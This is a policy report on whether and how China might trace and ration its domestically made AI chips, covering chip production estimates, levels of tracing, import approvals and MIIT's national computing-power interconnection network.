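# China's interest in tracing and controlling its own AI chips

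## Chips, agencies and the levels of tracing

Chip tracing, in AI policy, means establishing where an AI chip is and who holds it, and sometimes what it is doing. Most writing on the subject concerns American chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and American officials want to know where the chips they allow to be exported end up. But China now makes its own AI chips in large numbers, though still fewer than it needs. Chinese officials help decide who gets them, and the state is building a national system to register computing power. Beijing has also objected to tracking features in American chips. It is an open question whether it has reasons to want similar features in Chinese chips.

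### The chips and their makers

An accelerator is a chip specialised for training or running AI models. China's leading line is Huawei's Ascend. A finished accelerator packages one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory that feeds them data. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two logic dies. Its successor, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, attributes the split to a shortage of fast memory. The 950PR uses slower memory and suits processing a model's input, while the 950DT has the fast memory and suits generating the output. Huawei plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

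Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, now makes most of their logic dies. Earlier dies often came from abroad. McGuire says in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024.

The main rivals are Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon, with Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren among the smaller firms. Most of them want the same production lines. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) treats production capacity as a more immediate limit than design skill. Two unnamed people told Nikkei Asia that central and local governments help determine how much of that capacity each designer gets (the report appears in KrASIA as *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*).

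The research firm IDC estimated that Chinese makers supplied 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, as The Decoder reports in *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huawei shipped about 812,000, T-Head 265,000, and Kunlunxin and Cambricon 116,000 each.

The 2026 figures are much less certain, because the makers mostly do not publish sales. Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei, based on the supply of memory, the scarcest input, is 1.5 million chips: 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the older 910C with stockpiled and smuggled memory, 240,000 of the 950DT with Chinese memory and another 80,000 with smuggled memory. On paper, these would have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output for the year. McGuire, writing in December 2025, assumed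 1 million Huawei chips in the median case and 2 million in an aggressive one. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C and as many as 1.6 million dies across the whole line, according to a 2025 Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Counting dies as chips would double the output, because each chip uses two dies and 1.6 million dies make at most 800,000 chips.

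DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) gives an industry total of 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators for 2026, more than half of them Huawei's. This is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. Cambricon is aiming for about 500,000, a target that Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* treats with some doubt. Adding that target to Epoch AI's figure for Huawei gives 2 million, without counting T-Head or Kunlunxin. DIGITIMES also describes its figure as growth of 136 percent, which implies about 900,000 chips in 2025, while IDC gives 1.65 million. The two firms most likely define "high-end" differently. ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million* reports a much higher figure from an expert hosted by Deutsche Bank, but it probably covers a broader category.

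Factory yields add to the doubt. TrendForce, a Taipei research firm, has estimated that only about 20 percent of dies are usable on N+3, the SMIC process that Epoch AI and Nikkei Asia say is used for the Ascend 950. If that yield still holds, 1.5 million looks high. But forecasts have been too low before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire's aggressive case for 2025 doubled the top of that range to 800,000 Huawei chips, and IDC counted almost exactly that many. So outsiders could not estimate Ascend production to within a factor of two even while factories were making the chips. Chinese officials who help allocate factory capacity presumably know more.

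### Who does what in Beijing

Six bodies matter for what follows.

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates the electronics and telecoms industries, sets their technical standards and leads the plan to connect the country's computing centres.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, steers large investments, including where data centres go.
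- The National Data Administration, which sits under the planning commission, coordinates data policy and the national computing network.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and data security and runs cybersecurity reviews; it was this body that summoned Nvidia in July 2025.
- The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls and licenses the export of controlled goods and technology.
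- The General Administration of Customs checks cargo and declarations at the border.

These agencies are responsible for different stages of a chip's life. Customs officers deal with a chip only while it crosses a border, and MIIT's interest in computing power begins around when the chip is installed.

### Five levels of tracing

The coarsest level of tracing is the sales record, which lists the model, quantity, date and buyer. It requires only that the seller cooperate and the buyer give a real name. The buyer is the weak point, because they can hide behind a shell company. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, reports that anyone can set one up online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can need years to expose it. The record also doesn't show who holds a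 chip after it is resold. Some Chinese chips may never generate an invoice, because there is no outside buyer when a company such as Alibaba installs a T-Head chip in its own data centre. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects chips that internet companies design for themselves to take 23 percent of China's AI server market in 2026.

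A facility register lists data centres and how many chips each one holds, but doesn't identify individual chips. Operators must declare their stock, and inspectors must visit occasionally to verify the declarations. Inspections can also fail, because chips can be moved after an accurate count. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a data centre in Malaysia so that inspectors would find them there, and then shipped them to China.

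A register is still attractive because accelerators are installed in large groups, so a single entry could cover a whole site. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at one site in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

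A resource-pool identifier names a pool of computing that customers reach over a network, whatever hardware sits behind it. China's compute identifier is a code of this kind. It works like a bus route number, which identifies a service but not the vehicle that runs it. The operator has to register the pool and, to keep the register current, connect its management software so that it reports capacity and load. An operator can cheat by overstating the capacity, swapping the chips behind the code, or leaving some chips out of every pool.

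Device identity uses a secret cryptographic key that the factory places in each chip, while a matching public key is kept on a list. To check a chip, a verifier sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key, and the verifier tests the signature against the list. A forger can't pass this check by copying the label on the casing. Bank cards prove their identity to payment terminals in much the same way. The chipmaker has to install the keys and maintain the list for years, and the operator has to let the verifier's number reach the chip. Someone trying to evade the check can refuse to connect the chip, or try to extract the key in a laboratory and put it in another machine. A state-backed smuggler would have both ample resources and the hardware in hand, and CNAS warns that makers of commercial security features do not usually design them to withstand an attacker with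 both.

Location verification, the finest level of tracing, adds the chip's location. CNAS describes a version in which a server at a known site sends the chip a message, the chip signs and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after *t* milliseconds can be at most 300 × *t* / 2 kilometres away. If a server in Frankfurt receives the reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres and therefore not in China.

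Slow networks make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing makes it look nearer, so a fast answer proves that the chip is near the server, while a slow one proves very little. The method is also imprecise near borders, since a 600-kilometre radius around a server in Nanning, in southern China, includes Hanoi. The chipmaker, the operator and whoever runs the servers all have to take part. A holder can cheat by keeping the chip offline, or by extracting its key and answering from a machine close to the server. Location verification therefore depends on device identity, because timing an answer is pointless if anyone could have sent it.

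Tracing a chip's location more precisely does not necessarily show more about how it is used. The timing check reveals nothing about what the chip is computing, which CNAS considers an advantage. The software that manages a resource pool works two levels more coarsely, but it can report how busy the pool is hour by hour. A government that cares mainly about idle chips might therefore learn more from the pool software.

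### Tracing and control

In practice, the two finest levels of tracing need a hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a feature that a maker builds into AI hardware for security or governance. Such features are common elsewhere. Apple uses one to keep unauthorised software off iPhones, and Google uses one to check remotely that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption device whose built-in back door let officials read private data, as a discouraging example.

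CNAS groups location verification under this heading with two quite different tools. One limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so a buyer cannot join them into a cluster large enough to train a leading model. The other is an offline licence, which must be valid for the chip to run and is used up as the chip computes. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or switches off.

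Location verification is a form of tracing because it only provides information about a chip. The other two are forms of control because they change what the holder can do with it. Tracing and control are easily confused because a single name covers both. A simple test is what happens when a chip fails the check. If the chip keeps running as before and someone has only learned more about it, the check is tracing.

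Allocation controls chips before delivery. An official who decides how much factory capacity Cambricon gets influences who will own accelerators next year without tracing any chips, though checking later whether the chips went where they should does require tracing. Remote disablement, which means stopping or degrading a chip from a distance, happens after delivery. It need not involve tracing either, because an offline licence can expire in a chip whose location nobody knows.

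Real products don't fit these levels neatly. For example, servers send maintenance telemetry to their vendor, reporting temperature, faults and software versions so that problems can be repaired. If that data includes a device number and a network address, it amounts to tracing at close to the level of device identity, and also reveals the workload, even if nobody designed it for that. Who receives the data matters, because a government has it only if it can make the vendor hand it over. An operator can also block the outgoing traffic, and data centres that handle secrets have good reason to do so. If the same connection delivers updates that can stop the chip, the vendor also has a means of control, even if it never uses it.

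A software licence check can both trace a machine and control what runs on it. The program reports which machine it is on and checks whether someone has paid for the licence. If nobody has paid and the program merely shows a warning, the check has only traced the machine. If the program won't start, the check has also controlled the program, but the accelerator can still run other software. A licence that governs the hardware can control the chip itself. CNAS notes that some chip firms already offer operating licences that let them switch off certain chip features remotely. This is a form of remote disablement, even when its everyday purpose is to sell upgrades.

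Nearly every piece of electronics has a serial number, but if no one records or checks it, no one can use it to trace the device. If the seller writes the number on the invoice, it becomes part of a sales record, and if an inspector reads it off the rack, it strengthens a facility register. It never becomes a device identity, because anyone with a label printer can copy it. A rule that every chip must carry a number can look like a tracing system on paper, so unaudited serial numbers deserve some suspicion in the rest of this report.

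Beijing might want to trace Chinese accelerators for three reasons: to allocate scarce computing power, to control exports, and to review the security of the technology that Chinese networks run on. These goals may require different levels of tracing, and a system that works within China would not automatically help anyone abroad. A foreign government relying on a Chinese sales record, register or pool code would have to trust the Chinese official or firm that keeps it. Device identity and location verification could in principle let outsiders check for themselves, but only if they trusted the factory that installed the keys and China let their queries through.

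## Rationing scarce AI chips inside China

Chinese officials can influence who gets AI chips by dividing factory capacity among chip designers, telling data centres which brands to install, or refusing imports. Journalists have reported all three since late 2025, mostly citing unnamed sources.

### Who gets SMIC's output

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that shortages had become so acute that Chinese officials had begun intervening in how SMIC distributes its output and were trying to put Huawei's needs first (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025, *America’s semiconductor restrictions are biting in China*). The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Nikkei Asia published a similar account, which adds some support, but its two sources are also unnamed.

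Steering SMIC's production affects how many Ascends Huawei can build, but not who buys them, because SMIC makes dies for whichever designer ordered them. Huawei may still choose between DeepSeek, Tencent and its other customers itself, on commercial grounds. Some summaries of the Journal's story, however, read as if officials hand out finished chips. For example, Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options* describes them as overseeing the allocation of the remaining high-end parts.

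SMIC's public explanation is commercial as well. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November 2026 that demand from Chinese customers had grown faster than overall demand and that SMIC had adjusted its capacity to match, according to Ma's article in the state-run Global Times, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). Zhao also said SMIC had moved capacity freed by weak phone orders to specialty memory and power-management chips, according to IT之家's *中芯国际赵海军：智能手机和消费电子需求仍较为疲弱，本土化切换带动三领域增长* (2026). These statements don't rule out the government direction that the Journal reported, since a listed company that earns 7.8 percent of its revenue from American customers has good reasons not to advertise it. But Huawei might also have won most of the advanced capacity by being the biggest customer, since it shipped about half of all Chinese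 accelerator cards in 2025.

Officials may also gain little by steering more of SMIC's dies to Huawei. If memory is Huawei's scarcest input, as Epoch AI believes, the extra dies would yield few additional Ascends.

### The rule for state-funded data centres

*China Faces AI Chip Shortage Amid U.S. Restrictions* (Asia Business Daily, 2025) reports that the government ordered new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, in a directive that became public on 5 November 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that the directive also covers China's public cloud, the computing that companies such as Alibaba and Baidu sell to outside customers. Both accounts are second-hand, but the narrower one fits later events better, because officials went on to consider purchases of Nvidia chips by Alibaba, one of the country's largest cloud providers.

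The directive restricts which brands of chip publicly funded centres can buy, but it doesn't decide how many chips each centre gets. By itself, it worsens the shortage of Ascends, because it sends these centres to the same few suppliers that private firms are turning to. However, officials can verify compliance, because a publicly funded centre that filled its racks with Nvidia hardware would be breaking the rule, and an inspector could see that on a visit.

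### Permission to buy Nvidia chips

Chinese officials reportedly decide on chip imports company by company. In September 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily, China told its technology firms to stop ordering a lower-powered chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The United States then approved exports of the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip, and China held those back too.

The Chinese government relented a little in July 2026. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reported from one unnamed source that it would let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of foreign chips. According to The Information, ByteDance and DeepSeek were also on the list, and companies would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. The permission covered training models, but officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, which means running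 finished models for users. The government might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total.

Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s are sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing has not approved large-scale imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). One of Reuters' sources said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in recent months. Even if China imported the full reported quota, about 400,000 of the chips would remain in Hong Kong.

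An H200 does about as much arithmetic per second as an H100 and has more memory. Measured by arithmetic per second, the Hong Kong stockpile equals roughly two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output. So China's shortage is partly Beijing's own choice. Officials seem willing to leave these chips in a warehouse to protect demand for domestic chips and avoid depending on an American supplier. They may still care who gets the rest, but this shows that supplying every lab quickly is not their first priority.

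Reports about a different Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500 workstation graphics card, name the industry ministry, MIIT. Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* cites two people familiar with the matter. ChinaTechNews.com's *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) relays a report that the ministry asked firms how many cards they planned to buy and what for, and told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. When Reuters asked about the H200s in November, neither MIIT nor the state planning commission replied.

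These conditions matter for tracing because they concern how the chips are used. A company that receives 10,000 H200s for training could use them to run a chatbot the next day without moving them. To enforce such a condition, officials would need to know what jobs the chips run, or at least have the right to ask. The questions that journalists have described come before the purchase, when a company can claim almost any intended use.

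### How short the supply is

SMIC ran at 97.3 percent of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7 percent in the second, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026). Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank Investment Banking Group, gave a figure of 98 percent in Kok, Yew and Ng's *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (2026).

This utilisation figure, often cited as evidence of an AI chip shortage, is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers all of SMIC's factories, most of which make older and simpler chips. SMIC also doesn't report AI accelerators separately. It divides all its wafer revenue among phones, computers and tablets, consumer electronics, connected and wearable devices, and industry and cars. Zhao expects utilisation to dip slightly in the fourth quarter because SMIC is opening new capacity and running more engineering wafers,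 but that dip won't mean that Ascends have become easier to buy. A full production line can also produce few good chips, if TrendForce's low estimate of SMIC's yields is close to right.

Reports from the buyers' side are more direct. Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out in China by late August 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China, but Nvidia's H200 supply gap persists* (Liang, 2026). Ho told Kok and colleagues that buyers like DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips, though this is the remark of a single, named analyst.

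Such a wait is plausible because DeepSeek reportedly plans to use 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, half the chip's expected output for 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them. They would fill only part of a site planned at gigawatt scale. The schedule depends on how fast Huawei can produce the chips.

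Nvidia hardware is scarce too. One unnamed person told Reuters that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 percent of those orders, or about 150,000 to 300,000 cards.

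Demand for Chinese chips will probably grow in 2027. The advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that Chinese firms get roughly 30 percent of their AI computing power from data centres abroad. A US rule of November 2026 now threatens that supply. *China's tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (The News International, 2026) reports, citing Reuters' unnamed sources, that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may shift up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers.

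### Following 300 resold chips

A government that rations goods usually wants to know whether they stayed where it sent them. To see how much tracing this takes, suppose officials allot 2,000 Ascend chips to each of five state-funded computing centres. The centre in Lanzhou, in the north-west, then quietly sells 300 of its chips to a private firm in Shenzhen, on the south coast.

| Level of tracing | What officials could learn | How the centre or the buyer could hide the sale |
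|---|---|---|
| Sales record | Huawei delivered 2,000 chips to Lanzhou, which is still true | Neither has to do anything, as long as nobody reports the second sale |
| Facility register | An inspector who counts the chips finds 1,700 | The centre declares 2,000 and borrows 300 from another centre for the visit |
| Resource-pool identifier | The pool has 15 percent less capacity than 2,000 chips should provide | The centre overstates the capacity, or calls the missing chips spares |
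| Device identity | 300 particular chips don't answer, or answer from another firm's network | The centre reports them broken, and the buyer keeps them offline |
| Location verification | Chips that answer a server in Shenzhen within 2 milliseconds are within 300 kilometres of it, so they cannot be in Lanzhou | The buyer keeps them offline |

The sales record can't show that any chips were resold, but it does show that 2,000 were originally sold. Without that figure, nobody would know that a count of 1,700 is 300 short. The Shenzhen firm is unlikely to disclose the resale. If it keeps the 300 chips for its own work, they are not public computing power, so the national interconnection plan doesn't cover them.

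Spot checks against a register can detect missing chips even if the inspector checks only a small sample. Suppose the register lists a serial number and rack position for every chip, and an inspector arrives unannounced and asks to see 20 of Lanzhou's 2,000 chips, picked at random. Since 15 percent are gone, each pick has an 85 percent chance of being a chip that is still there. The chance that all 20 are there is 0.85 to the power of 20, or about 4 percent, so an afternoon's inspection would catch the sale about 96 percent of the time.

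Spreading the sale across centres makes it only slightly harder to catch. If each of the five centres sold 60 chips, or 3 percent of its stock, 20 picks at a single centre would find a gap less than half the time. But with 20 picks at each of the five centres, or 100 in total, the chance of missing every gap is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 percent.

An inspector who checks serial numbers would notice borrowed chips unless the centre's staff relabelled them. Device identity would defeat relabelling, and this is probably the best argument for using it within China. But a centre would struggle to borrow 300 accelerators and relabel them overnight before an unannounced visit.

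Location verification would be most useful for finding chips after they go missing. Even then, Chinese officials would find it easier to ask the manager of the Lanzhou centre, because they fund the centre, can inspect its accounts and can punish anyone who lies. American officials looking for a chip that disappeared in Malaysia have much less power over the people who know where it went, so they have more reason to want location verification.

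Even the finest levels of tracing would miss some variations on this case. Suppose the Lanzhou centre keeps all 2,000 chips in its racks but secretly rents 300 of them to the Shenzhen firm full time. The count would be correct and every chip would be in the right place, so officials could discover the arrangement only from records of who uses the pool. Or suppose the centre asked for more chips than it needed, and 300 sit switched on but idle. Those chips would pass daily identity and location checks, but the pool's management software would reveal them within hours if its reports were not falsified.

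### Whether sales records are enough

Rationing may not need even a register, because the Chinese market has few sellers and a handful of very large buyers. Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped almost four-fifths of the Chinese cards that IDC counted in 2025. Huawei will remain Tencent's largest domestic supplier in 2027, ByteDance buys from Huawei and Cambricon while developing its own chips, and Alibaba is increasing its spending on T-Head, which it owns, according to The News International. Officials could learn where most of the chips went by asking the four sellers for their order books, and could ask them directly to change where next year's chips go.

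The Hong Kong stockpile is good evidence for this view. Officials reportedly told ByteDance and Tencent to keep their first H200 shipments there. Months later, about 600,000 chips were still in the city, although servers with the same chips were selling across the border for three times the previous year's price. Keeping the chips there required no tracking feature, because a company of ByteDance's size wants many things from the Chinese government and would be foolish to risk them for one shipment. Customs inspections also help at the border, but they don't cover chips moving between mainland cities such as Lanzhou and Shenzhen.

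Orders are less effective against people who have less to lose. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Tom's Hardware describes Chinese companies buying second-hand Nvidia accelerators and using grey-market brokers. According to The Asia Business Daily, the Wall Street Journal obtained contracts for more than 16 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which smugglers shipped as small components for reassembly in China. The contracts are stronger evidence than the other reports because they don't depend on anyone's memory or motives.

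All of that trade is in Nvidia hardware, so it supports the case for tracing Ascends only by analogy. Buyers would have much the same motive to seek out smuggled Ascends. The 910C has sold out, the newest chips take over a year to arrive, and Ho expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to have to rent computing power from their own rivals. A start-up in that position might pay well for 300 chips from Lanzhou. But an Ascend is probably a worse chip to smuggle than an H200, because it is less useful for training and its owner will eventually want software updates or spare parts from Huawei, which could notice that it never sold the owner any chips.

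Subsidy fraud would give officials a different reason to check. Several local governments have begun paying part of data centres' electricity costs, according to The Asia Business Daily, and the state pays for whole centres on condition that they use Chinese chips. An operator could claim money for accelerators it never installed, or install Ascends to satisfy the directive and do its real work on Nvidia chips. These examples are hypothetical, and the subsidies are not evidence that fraud has occurred. Officials could detect some false claims about power with an electricity meter, and missing chips by inspecting the racks, without anything built into the accelerators.

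The clues about hoarding come from chip orders. Customers who expect Nvidia to fill a tenth of their orders have a reason to ask for more than they need, so some of those 3 million RTX cards may be insurance rather than real demand. That is only a suspicion about orders for an American product, and it is little evidence of whether Ascends are sitting idle. The largest stock of unused chips in any of these reports is in Hong Kong, because Beijing won't let those chips into the mainland.

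Sales records and telephone calls therefore cover most of the Chinese market by volume, but not the smaller centres and brokers. A register with unannounced spot checks would probably be enough to deal with resale and subsidy fraud there, so officials would have little need to build tracing into the chips. Hoarding is harder to detect through spot checks because the chips are where they should be. One aim of pooling capacity in the national computing network is to use idle chips, and officials who want to do this need regular readings of how much of each pool is in use.

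## How the national computing network identifies and monitors computing power

MIIT is building a national computing network mainly to put idle capacity to use. Its communications bureau said in *提升我国公共算力使用效率和服务水平* (2025) that China's computing resources were underused, hard to combine across regions and chip types, and poorly matched to demand. The bureau wants computing power to be as easy to get as water and electricity.

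Customers have trouble finding spare computing power partly because many of them are in the east, while the government has since 2022 steered data centres towards the west, where land and clean electricity are cheap. The centres also belong to different owners and run on different chips, so a customer may not know which ones have capacity to spare. *湖北搭建国家算力互联互通“立交桥”* (戴, 王 and 邹, 2026), in the Hubei Daily, describes a centre called Guoxin No. 1 in the mountains of Zhuxi county, Hubei. Its general manager, Lü Xiaochen, says that finding customers used to be hard, and expects the network to make the centre easier to find.

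### Idle capacity in a shortage

A country that is short of AI chips can still have idle ones if buyers want different chips. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, wrote in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) that some AI computing centres are much busier than others. It said that centres built by local governments and state-owned companies, in particular, were delivering too little.

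Size is one likely reason. Computing capacity is usually measured in petaFLOPS (a thousand trillion operations per second) or exaFLOPS (a thousand petaFLOPS). According to CAICT, training a leading model takes a cluster of about ten thousand high-end cards with a total capacity of at least one exaFLOPS. A centre with a few hundred petaFLOPS can train small models, adapt existing ones or run finished ones. A lab short of training chips therefore gains little from five half-empty small centres in different provinces, though it could use them to run finished models for its customers.

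Some of the idle capacity is in ordinary processors rather than AI chips. The Chongqing city government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) aims to make much better use of this general-purpose computing, but connecting it to a national network won't shorten the wait for Ascend chips.

The official measure of utilisation counts racks, which makes it hard to tell how much capacity is idle. *名词解释*, a glossary on the Beijing city government's website, defines a data centre's utilisation as the racks in use divided by all its racks. If a centre has filled 700 of its 1,000 racks and the chips in them work a fifth of the time, its official utilisation is 70 percent, but it is using only 14 percent of the computing power it could house.

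*算力经济发展研究报告（2025年）* (CAICT, 2025) reports 78 percent resource utilisation for a scheduling platform in Shenzhen. The figure comes from a chapter of model cases, and CAICT doesn't explain there how the operator calculated it, so it is a poor guide to utilisation in a mountain county in Hubei.

Customers had used 1.407 billion card-hours of public AI computing as of December 2025, according to 李 (2026) in the Securities Daily. A card-hour is one accelerator card working for one hour, so the figure measures total use, not the share of capacity in use. If that total covers a single year, it equals about 160,000 cards running around the clock (1.407 billion divided by 8,760 hours). That is no more than DeepSeek plans for its one site in Inner Mongolia, and only 4 percent of the cards that IDC counted as shipped in China in 2025 alone. Idle chips may account for some of the gap, but much of it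 is probably chips that companies keep for their own work, which the public computing figure excludes.

Demand for AI computing is also spreading out. In *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), CAICT writes that training large models accounts for over 70 percent of this demand today, and that running them will account for over 70 percent in future. The figure for training looks doubtful, since a footnote in the same report cites IDC data that put running models at 58.5 percent of cloud AI computing in 2022. The predicted shift towards running models is less controversial. That work can be split among many sites more easily than training usually can, which gives small, underused centres a better chance of attracting it.

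### The 2025 plan and its deadlines

MIIT issued its interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), in May 2025. By 2026 it wanted a fairly complete set of standards, identifiers and rules. It also wanted working platforms at national, regional and industry level, and connections to the public computing power of the country's leading suppliers. By 2028 it wants standard connections to "basically" cover public computing power nationwide, a loose target that gives MIIT a lot of latitude in deciding whether it has been met.

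Officials call the network's structure "1+M+N". One national node oversees identifiers and monitoring for the whole country. Regional nodes register and schedule the computing power in their province, and industry nodes serve customers in a particular field, such as finance or manufacturing.

The national node was ready by February 2026, when MIIT invited applications for the others. By early September, it had approved 17 provinces and province-level cities to build regional nodes, according to *我省入选国家算力互联互通区域节点* (孙, 2026). More than 400 companies formed 245 groups to apply for the industry nodes, and 38 of the groups were selected in November, according to *国家算力互联互通“1+M+N”行业节点培育名单公布* (朱 and 李, 2026).

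Most of these approvals are permission to build nodes. *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026) lists the local branches of three telecoms companies and the provincial power grid as operators of that province's node, but the communications regulator still had to get it built. A consortium led by China Southern Power Grid aims to finish the industry node for electricity in 2027. In mid-October, the Hubei Daily found that there were no national operating rules for the regional nodes yet. An industry insider told the newspaper that the chosen provinces should use the time to prepare.

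MIIT will therefore probably miss part of its 2026 target. However, several places already had their own platforms before the approvals, and CAICT describes working examples in Shanghai, Hubei, Shenzhen and Sichuan. Much of the remaining work is to make such platforms use the same codes and interfaces, which is probably harder to speed up than building a data centre.

### One centre's way into the network

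Guoxin No. 1 had not yet connected when the Hubei Daily wrote about it, but the procedure for connecting is public. *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, the construction scheme for the nodes, describes it, and Shanghai's government attached the scheme to its March 2026 call for industry nodes.

The centre's staff would first register with the service centre, the regional node's front office. After certifying the company, the regional node uses its identifier management system to issue a unique compute identifier for the centre's resources. The national node, which keeps identifiers unique across the country, then records the new one, and the regional node adds it to its own library. Guoxin No. 1 has now formally entered the network and the market, but customers cannot use it yet.

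Guoxin's engineers would next link their management software to the regional node's system for gathering resources through a standard interface. Suppose a design firm in Wuhan needs computing power for a week. It submits a request to the service centre, which searches the connected pools for enough capacity of the right type and checks the network routes to each. If Guoxin No. 1 is the best match, the job goes to Zhuxi county. A company that wants to resell or schedule other people's computing power also has to register, and gets a separate qualification.

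From then on the regional node monitors the centre. Its monitoring system collects readings in real time from the supplier of the computing power, the platform, the scheduling system and the applications that customers run. The readings come through an identifier gateway, which is network equipment or software that passes them on under the pool's code. The regional node then sends them to the national node.

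The scheme describes the readings only as business information, but CAICT says the identifiers and gateways let the network recognise the type of computing power, its specification and its current load. An official in Wuhan could see, for example, that Guoxin's pool was 30 percent busy on a Tuesday afternoon.

The readings from applications could also help officials check whether companies use imported chips for training, as the reported import conditions require. But chips that ByteDance owns and uses for its own models are unlikely to count as public computing power, so the network would miss the buyers that the training requirement is aimed at.

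Regulators control the two systems that matter most for tracing. Under the scheme, companies build the service centre and the systems that gather and select resources, and officials class these as market services. The communications administrations, MIIT's provincial branches, build the identifier management and monitoring systems as part of their supervisory duties. So from the start, the code both helps customers find computing power and gives the regulator a record of who is offering it.

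Industry nodes must connect to a regional node and accept supervision from the local regulator. They don't have their own identifier management or monitoring systems. Shanghai also requires the operator of an industry node to have no serious breach of trust on its record from the past three years and, unless it is a public institution, to hold a telecoms licence. Companies that could lose this licence have a good reason to keep supplying monitoring data.

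### What the code describes

Under MIIT's plan, a compute identifier describes a resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. For Guoxin No. 1, these might be the company's name, the field it serves, Zhuxi county, AI computing and a capacity in petaFLOPS.

The plan provides for assigning these codes to pools of resources, containers (packaged pieces of software), and the programming interfaces through which customers call a service.

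A capacity figure doesn't show which chips are in the pool. By their published specifications, about 125 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips or about 100 of Nvidia's H100s would supply 100 petaFLOPS at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI work. A state-funded centre could therefore declare Ascend chips, install Nvidia ones against the rules and still report the right total. Even if the specification also names the chip model, the operator fills in the form and could enter a false one.

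Owners also declare the location of their pools, and the scheme doesn't check whether a pool is in the county its owner named. Officials may not need to check, since a building with its own electricity supply is hard to hide from a local government that probably helped pay for it.

A bigger limitation is that the plan covers only public computing power, a term it never defines. The term clearly includes a company that rents out chips by the hour, and it excludes a bank that runs its own fraud-detection models on its own chips. DeepSeek's planned cluster in Inner Mongolia is harder to classify. Its customers would be buying a model's answers rather than computing power, but the codes can cover programming interfaces. If MIIT leaves such clusters out, the network will miss some of the largest groups of Ascend chips in the country.

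The plan and the scheme also set no penalty for not joining. MIIT describes its approach as market-led with a push from government, and suppliers join because they want customers. Joining suits a half-empty centre like Guoxin No. 1, but it has little appeal for a company whose chips are fully booked and none for one that bought smuggled chips.

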